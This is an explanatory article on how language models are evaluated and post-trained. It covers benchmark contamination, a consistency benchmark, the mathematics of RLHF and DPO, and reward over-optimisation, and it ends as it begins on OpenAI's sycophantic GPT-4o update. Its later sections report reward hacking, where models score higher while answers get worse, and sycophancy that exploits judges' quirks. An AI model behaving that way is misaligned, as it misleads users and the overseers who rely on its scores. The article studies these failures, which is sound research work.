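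Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on it. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drop. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had been trained on it, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having memorised the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, which learned from worked solutions, passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version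 does best on the benchmark.

Exposure to a test doesn't always lead to a drop, either. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data, so they lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

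*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied leakage by training small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on web text with test questions from the MATH benchmark added. Researchers can fit a curve that predicts how a model's error falls with more compute, and such curves level off above zero. Adding a single copy of the test set lowered a model's error below the level its curve predicted for unlimited compute on clean data. This advantage depended on how randomly the model chose tokens and on the length of the solution, and it shrank with further training on fresh text.

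Leaks also affect benchmarks that developers use to compare leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, because of contamination. In one of OpenAI's examples, quoted by Zheng, Lin and colleagues in slides for a machine learning conference, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and reference solution when given only the task's identification code.

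The most detailed recent evidence is in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which uses "benchleaking" only when the test examples themselves enter training, and "benchmaxxing" for training on similar material to raise a score. To test for benchmaxxing, the researchers used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The success rate of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both kept about four fifths of their original score, so most of the skill carried over.

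The changed tasks may also have been somewhat harder. Comparisons between different benchmarks are even less certain. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older programming benchmark and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that contamination may have inflated scores on the older one. But DeepSWE was hard for every model when it came out in May 2026, and the best scored only 70%.

Copied text is stronger evidence. The researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, a few solved examples and one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The model answered the problem, then wrote out the next four problems in the test set with their reference solutions and a misspelling of "example" from the original. The researchers recovered 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K from ERNIE this way, but only 9% and 1% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

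They then marked every leaked example as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is deliberately severe. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91 to 17, although it could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them beforehand. To find out how many, somebody would have to test it on new problems of the same difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with earlier models.

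### Humanity's First Exam

To build their benchmark, Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sorted elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media into categories such as counting objects and following unusual instructions. They then wrote new questions in each category and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

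For each question, the team wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but needed the same skill. At least one model also had to answer each variant incorrectly. Four people tried every original question, and the team dropped any that fewer than three of the four solved. After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained, or 544 questions. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in this final set.

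The team put each question six times to 18 models, without calculators or other tools, and measured both accuracy and consistency. A model that gets a question right on five of six tries has an accuracy of 83%. The chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the mistake. The strictest score requires four correct tries on each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all.

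| Model | Accuracy on a single try | Chance of 16 correct tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest reasoning effort | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest reasoning effort | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 84.5% | 51.7% |

The questions come from May to July 2026, and the team used the mistakes of GPT-5.5 and other models to decide which ones to keep. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly all of them right on a single try. The selection put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, but this probably explains little of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in the selection, scored only 87.2%. Training on published failures is also an unlikely explanation, since the team had written the questions from scratch. Developers may have trained their models more on counting and reading pictures,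 or the newer models may have improved for other reasons.

The families also show that one failure can reveal little about whether a model lacks a skill. A model that lacked the skill altogether would tend to fail all four questions in a family. But in 61% to 85% of the families where each of the top 12 models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one question and got the other three right on all six tries. Different models often made mistakes on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

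If a model already gets the other three questions right every time, correcting the fourth can't improve its performance on them. The breadth would be zero, and the correction would count as a patch even if there was nothing else to fix. Testers should therefore measure breadth on variants that the old version also tends to fail.

Another language model classified the wrong answers and attributed about 73% of them to misperceiving a picture. It attributed 8% to either giving the usual answer to a familiar puzzle despite a changed detail or accepting a false premise. Memorising well-known puzzles would lead a model to give the usual answer when a detail has changed.

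The benchmark is less suited to finding backsliding, because it excludes questions that all the selection models answered correctly every time. A new model could get worse at such questions without losing any points. The benchmark could help detect training on the test, because the team published 28 of the families and kept the other 108 private. If a later model improves much more on the published families than on the private ones, its developers have probably trained it on the published questions or close copies of them.

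## How reinforcement learning from human feedback turns judgements into corrections

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extends human judgements to answers that nobody has judged, because a reward model trained on people's comparisons can score those answers too. When developers instead correct a failure by storing the right answer, the correction helps with little beyond that question.

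### Backflips and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They wanted to teach tasks, such as a backflip, that people can recognise when done well but can't easily demonstrate or define in code. Having a person score every attempt would be impractical, because this kind of training can take thousands of hours of practice.

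Three processes ran at the same time. In one, the robot or game player practised, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that a second network predicted. Another process picked pairs of one- to two-second video clips from this practice and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. The last process trained the second network to predict these choices. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over each comparison and saw less than 1% of the practice. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach the backflip.

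The contractors knew little about the training and received only one or two sentences about the task. A program chose pairs of clips for which several versions of the reward network made different predictions, although in some tasks this made the results worse. A contractor could therefore improve a backflip without being able to say what was wrong with it.

### The same loop for a language model

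OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, the family of models that it made the default in January 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they did this with about 40 contractors:

1. Collect prompts. Most came from customers who were trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, with at most 200 from any one user. Contractors wrote the earliest prompts themselves, because customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions.
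2. Train on example answers. The team assembled about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
3. Sample several answers to each new prompt from the resulting model.
4. Have people compare the answers. A contractor ranked between four and nine at a time. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so this was quicker than showing the pairs separately.
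5. Fit a reward model to the comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts.
6. Train the language model against the reward model. This step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely.
7. Look for new failures, collect comparisons of the improved model's answers, and repeat.

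Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers could repeat the comparisons and the training continuously, but most of their own comparisons used answers from models trained only by imitation. Later developers made much more use of this repetition.

### From choices to scores

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

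P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r_w − r_l)

y_w is the answer the person chose (the winner), y_l is the one they rejected (the loser), and r_w and r_l are their rewards. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that someone prefers y_w is 50%. If y_w's reward is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%, and at 4 points it is 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change the predictions.

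The reward model starts with poor predictions, and training reduces its loss on each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Using the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The training program changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. If people tend to prefer direct answers to evasive ones, direct answers will come to score higher, even if nobody has mentioned directness.

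People's choices are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same answer only 68% of the time. The formula allows for some noise. If 88% of people prefer one answer to another, the loss is lowest when the gap between the answers' scores is 2 points, so the reward model can learn what share of people prefer each answer. Developers also reduce the noise. At least three people judged each pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons, which keeps only the three judgements that agree most closely.

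### Training the model against the scores

In the next stage the language model learns to give answers that score well without moving too far from where it started. Developers write this goal as a quantity to make as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π stands for the model in training, described by the probability it gives to each possible answer. π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that has learned from example answers. The expected reward is the average score of the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved away from π_ref:

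KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The penalty is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

For any set of rewards, one model does best:

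π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here exp(r(y)/β) means e raised to the power r(y)/β, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the total, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving this for π(y) gives the formula, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

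Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The starting model gives the good answer with probability 0.2, so its odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25 to 1. The good answer's reward is 2 points higher than the bad one's. With β = 1, training multiplies the good answer's odds by e², about 7.4. The new odds are 1.85 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.65.

The best model still gives the bad answer a third of the time. The table shows why, using a reward of 0 for the bad answer and 2 for the good one.

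| Probability of the good answer | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (starting model) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 (best model) | 1.30 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 (always the good answer) | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Always giving the good answer would earn the most reward, but the penalty would more than cancel the gain. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the model can shift further towards the good answer. With β = 0.5, the good answer's odds increase by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and its probability rises to about 0.93.

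A developer can't directly calculate the best model for real prompts, because Z is a sum over every possible piece of text. PPO instead works towards the best model by trial and error, using answers sampled from the model being trained. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) therefore calls it a simplifying assumption that a trained model follows the formula.

### Why rare answers tend to stay rare

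Now suppose the good answer starts with a probability of one in a million, with the same reward gap of 2. Its probability rises to about 7 in a million with β = 1, and to about 55 in a million with β = 0.5, so users would still almost never see it. If the starting probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves more generally that the best model can give exactly the same set of answers as the starting model, and that any answer's probability can change only by a limited amount.

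Developers often use a much smaller β than in this example. Meta's report on its second generation of open models, *Llama 2* (2023), gives values of 0.01 and 0.005. Even with a β of 0.1, the formula would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to more than 99% if the reward gap were 2, so the penalty would no longer be what keeps such an answer rare.

The method is limited because training can reward only answers that the model produces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained the language model to imitate it. An answer with a probability of 0.2 has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, but an answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of appearing in thirty. For the earlier Llama 2, Meta measured the room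 for improvement by sampling up to 100 answers to each prompt. The best score rose with the number of samples, while the median stayed the same. This gap is roughly what the model could gain by learning to give its best answers more often.

RLHF mostly amplifies what a model can already produce, so its corrections depend on pretraining. People can prefer a correct answer only if the base model sometimes produces one. Otherwise, they are choosing between wrong answers.

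The limit is less strict than the example suggests. Any exact wording of a long answer is very improbable, so the limit depends on how often the model gives an answer of the right kind. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so practice on easier problems may make good answers to harder ones more common, and the next round can then reward those. Labellers can also supply some of the skill the model lacks. Llama 3's labellers could edit the answer they had chosen, and the team ranked the edited version above both originals.

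### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Since the formula gives the best model for any set of rewards, one can also turn it around and work out the rewards for which a given model would be best:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels it. People's choices depend only on that difference. In the example with β = 1, training raised the good answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.65 and lowered the bad one's from 0.8 to 0.35. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.18 and −0.82. They differ by 2, the reward gap the example started with.

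Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

The training program can now adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. The language model doesn't need to generate any answers during this training, so the method is simpler and takes less computation than PPO. The Olmo 3 team used DPO for its preference stage.

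In theory, DPO and RLHF with PPO lead to the same best model if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but their results can differ in practice. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO keeps generating new ones and having them scored. A model trained with DPO can also score answers, using the ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's, but it tends to be less accurate on new answers than a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates why.

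Many developers therefore combine the two. The Llama 3 team kept a reward model to select answers for imitation, then applied DPO, which took less compute than PPO and gave better results on instruction-following tests. In *Command A* (2025), the Canadian company Cohere alternated between training on fixed comparisons and RLHF on fresh answers, and found that this helped preserve earlier gains.

### How a judgement reaches prompts that nobody judged

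Smith suspected that someone had written GPT-3's answer to the question about a match or a bat by hand. If so, that fix would not have taught the model how to answer the question about a match or a box. A reward model trained on a preference for direct answers could score replies to both questions, and to thousands of others. This let OpenAI train InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts without asking anyone to judge the answers.

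Training on written examples can also carry over to new prompts, but somebody has to write a good answer for each example. Comparing answers is usually easier than writing them. Once the reward model is trained, it can score as many new answers as computers can generate.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its training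 data was in English and very little involved code. The team showed only a few examples of this, and the model often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

A reward model can be less accurate at predicting people's choices in comparisons collected after its training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in the latest batch of that data, but only 56% to 58% in three batches from the following months, where guessing would get 50%. For choices that people made during live conversations, it did no better than guessing on the later batches. After the team added the December comparisons to the training data, accuracy on the December batch was 74.2%.

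Some of the low accuracy reflects disagreement between people. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Training barely improved the reward model's accuracy when tested against one randomly chosen person's judgement. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. But disagreement can't easily explain why one reward model did so much worse on later batches than on its own. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

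The Llama 2 team gives another reason for collecting new comparisons. As training changes the language model, its answers become unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores quickly become less reliable. The team therefore collected comparisons every week, using answers from the newest versions of the model.

### Who makes the diagnosis

Labellers help find failures when they mark one answer as worse than another, but they seldom explain why. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, people chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and did not have to explain their choice. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers and also ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

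The people who run the project decide what the labellers see and what they should value. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions and answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room. They decided to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also studied the trained model's mistakes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately. The team suspected that this came from its own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility. The labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

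When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The team suspected that too few training prompts contained false assumptions. They expected that training on prompts designed to provoke either fault would greatly reduce it, but had not yet tested this. The two faults called for different remedies, and a contractor ranking a few answers could not know the cause of either.

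#### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta repeated the loop for Llama 2, using more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons to produce five versions with RLHF. Labellers wrote the prompts and chose between two answers. Up to the third version, each model learned only from answers sampled from the version before it. The scores kept improving, but staff who read the answers noticed that the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. They suspected that the model was forgetting earlier skills, so they added the best answers from all previous versions to the training data. The Llama 2 report says that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

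Early versions also forgot standing instructions. A model told to act as Napoleon might drop the role after a few exchanges. The team attached the instruction to every message from the user and let the model reply. It then deleted the instruction from all messages except the first and trained the model on the result, so that the model learned to behave as if it had just been reminded. Afterwards the model kept to such instructions for more than 20 turns. It also kept to an instruction to answer only in haiku, although the training had not included instructions of that kind, which suggests that the correction generalised beyond the training examples.

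Meta refined Llama 3 in six rounds, each with new comparisons and example answers. As the model improved, the team asked for harder prompts in the areas where it lagged. In mathematics, staff listed skills, found the ones in which the model was weak, and asked people to write prompts for those. The training data, much of it written by earlier models, contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so staff removed or edited those examples. They also limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". In programming, they identified four problems, including syntax errors and difficulty in fixing bugs, and had models generate about 2.7 million practice examples. Many of these corrections were made by changing the example answers rather than through comparisons, so RLHF doesn't account for all the gains between rounds.

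#### More recent models

Some faults are too rare for ordinary comparisons to correct efficiently. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a paper on a Chinese open model, mentions answers that mix languages, repeat themselves or have broken formatting, often in less than 1% of outputs. If a fault appears in 1% of answers, 1,000 answers contain only about ten examples to penalise. The team therefore put much of its diagnostic work into choosing prompts that were especially likely to trigger these faults, then trained the model on those prompts and penalised the faults.

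Nie and colleagues changed the questions they put to labellers as new failures appeared, but kept two throughout, one about needless refusals and one about stock phrases. Their model sometimes replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and they found that the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. To correct this, they collected extra comparisons and added training examples based on failures in real conversations. On a set of difficult test prompts, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. They give no separate figure for the conversations in which they found the problem, so it is unclear how widely the correction worked.

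Programs can help to find failures. Nie and colleagues first looked for prompts on which the model's answers had low average scores. But long conversations got low scores regardless of the quality of the answers, so this method selected four times too many romantic and role-playing prompts. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several answers varied most. A program could apply either rule, but people had to notice that the first one was misleading.

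The team also tested whether the model was using more emojis as training went on because the reward model gave higher scores to answers that contained them. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and began cleaning the conversations they used as training prompts.

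## What human feedback has and has not added to models' abilities

Many of the problems Meta's staff corrected with human feedback were in how the model replied, such as using too many emojis or the wrong language. It is harder to tell whether feedback also lets a model do more, because a model that starts answering questions properly looks more capable even if it has learned nothing new.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

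About 40 OpenAI contractors compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time.

InstructGPT had this advantage partly because GPT-3 wasn't told what to do with a prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text, with examples, that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the best one, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT, but only 71% of the time. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt is a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt is a question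 about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, although it answered the question on about half of its tries.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, human feedback had made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They measured helpfulness by preference. A contractor chose the answer that seemed better without knowing what the customer wanted it for, and usually only one contractor judged each pair. These choices don't show whether the preferred answer was correct, or whether the other model could have matched it with a clearer prompt. The results also depend on the mix of prompts, of which about 57% called for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions.

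Training on customers' prompts made the largest model worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks. OpenAI called this drop in performance an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | With human feedback | With human feedback and pretraining text |
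|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The team also tried strengthening the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not undo the losses.

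Human feedback made models more truthful, though not at every size. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Many of the questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could have exaggerated the gain, but the larger InstructGPT models also did better on the remaining questions. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, however, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though contractors preferred its answers to those of a model over 100 times larger.

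### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version trained on human feedback, using multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the feedback-trained version 74.0%. Some scores rose and others fell. The score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose from 67.0% to 72.0%, while the score on the math section of the SAT, a college admission test, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

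OpenAI included solved questions with explanations in each exam prompt, so the base model could see what kind of answer to give. This removed one of the main advantages that human feedback gives a model. The comparison is therefore good evidence about knowledge and reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how useful the base model would have been to someone who typed in a question without examples.

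On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in about the top 10%. Human feedback is unlikely to account for a gain of that size if it added almost nothing to GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams. The gain probably came from pretraining, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement was due to scale.

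Human feedback did change other results. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. It improved greatly after training on feedback, although OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data included the benchmark's questions. Post-training also made the model's probabilities much less accurate. Before post-training, answers the model gave a probability of 80% were right roughly 80% of the time.

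### A thousand chosen examples

If post-training mostly teaches a model how to present what it knows, a small amount of it should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by training a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 examples from online forums and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

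Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 58% with Google's Bard, and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%.

DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so comparing it with LIMA doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Zhou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training LIMA's base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA's answers. In trials with a smaller model, varied prompts and carefully filtered answers improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind did little. A small training set can still take a lot of human judgement, since someone has to decide which examples to include.

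### Bringing out abilities or adding them

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. OpenAI had described InstructGPT similarly in 2022, saying that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

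The hypothesis is hard to test without a definition of what it means for a base model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone has to add:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Solving school arithmetic problems from scratch would presumably take a very long program, because it would have to process English. If a short program is enough once it can use the base model, the model already held most of the information needed. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some of the mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks tested,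 a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, was enough for strong performance.

Getting the best performance out of a base model usually took much longer programs, from megabytes to gigabytes in size. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, since post-training made existing performance easier to reach. But in practice, a user of the base model does not have an ability that takes gigabytes of additions to bring out. The measure also counts only the finished program, so if developers tried hundreds of corrections before finding the few kilobytes that help, the measure would leave out that diagnostic work.

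The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), which calls it "at best, an over-simplification". The researchers trained models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on benchmarks with objectively correct answers. Scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts kept rising along a power law, a curve that also describes gains from pretraining. Style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, according to a summary of this work in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026). This may explain why LIMA did so well with 1,000 examples. The people judging its answers read things like travel plans and advice, where good style matters a lot, and a mathematics benchmark might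 have shown a larger deficit.

Rising scores don't prove that a model has gained a new ability, because it may only have become more reliable. Researchers can check by giving the base model many tries at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 arithmetic problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved them about 24% of the time on a single try, but it solved all of them within 64 tries. Other training can expand what a model is able to solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher's guidance on a few hard problems raised the share that a model could solve within 256 tries. Both experiments used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning rather than to match people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

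Post-training can also make an ability harder to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) links post-training to a decline in models' ability to recognise text they had written, although an earlier study found the opposite. The models still represented the relevant information about the text, but in some, including the reasoning version of Olmo 3, less of it was available at the point where the model gives its answer.

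The hypothesis holds fairly well for training on preferences, which mainly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. It holds less well for post-training as a whole, because training on large sets of worked examples improves a model's reasoning, not just the format of its answers. For users, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability, because someone who can't recognise the right answer gains little from a model that finds it once in 64 tries.

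### When a higher reward means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates the human judgements it learned from, so training against it also rewards answers that it mistakenly scores too highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If training continues for too long, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

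Measuring this with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They defined its scores as the true standard and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

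They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. The gold reward followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the small reward model's errors reduce it. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

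The table works through the best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

A divergence of 4 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and a divergence of 9 to picking the best of about 22,000. In this example, picking from the larger set would produce a worse answer, even though the small reward model would score it higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

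Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. The penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that model. It worked like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Ouyang and colleagues had found that people rated InstructGPT poorly both without the penalty and with a very strong one.

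Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged the answers. Correcting for the length of answers did not help and may have made over-optimisation worse.

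These experiments cover only failures in which the reward doesn't match the human judgements it is meant to predict. Correction by preference can also fail when people prefer an answer that is bad for them, because even a reward that predicted their choices perfectly would train the model to give that answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how this can happen in a product. The update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge answers to look preferable, without improving the answers.

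#### What OpenAI changed

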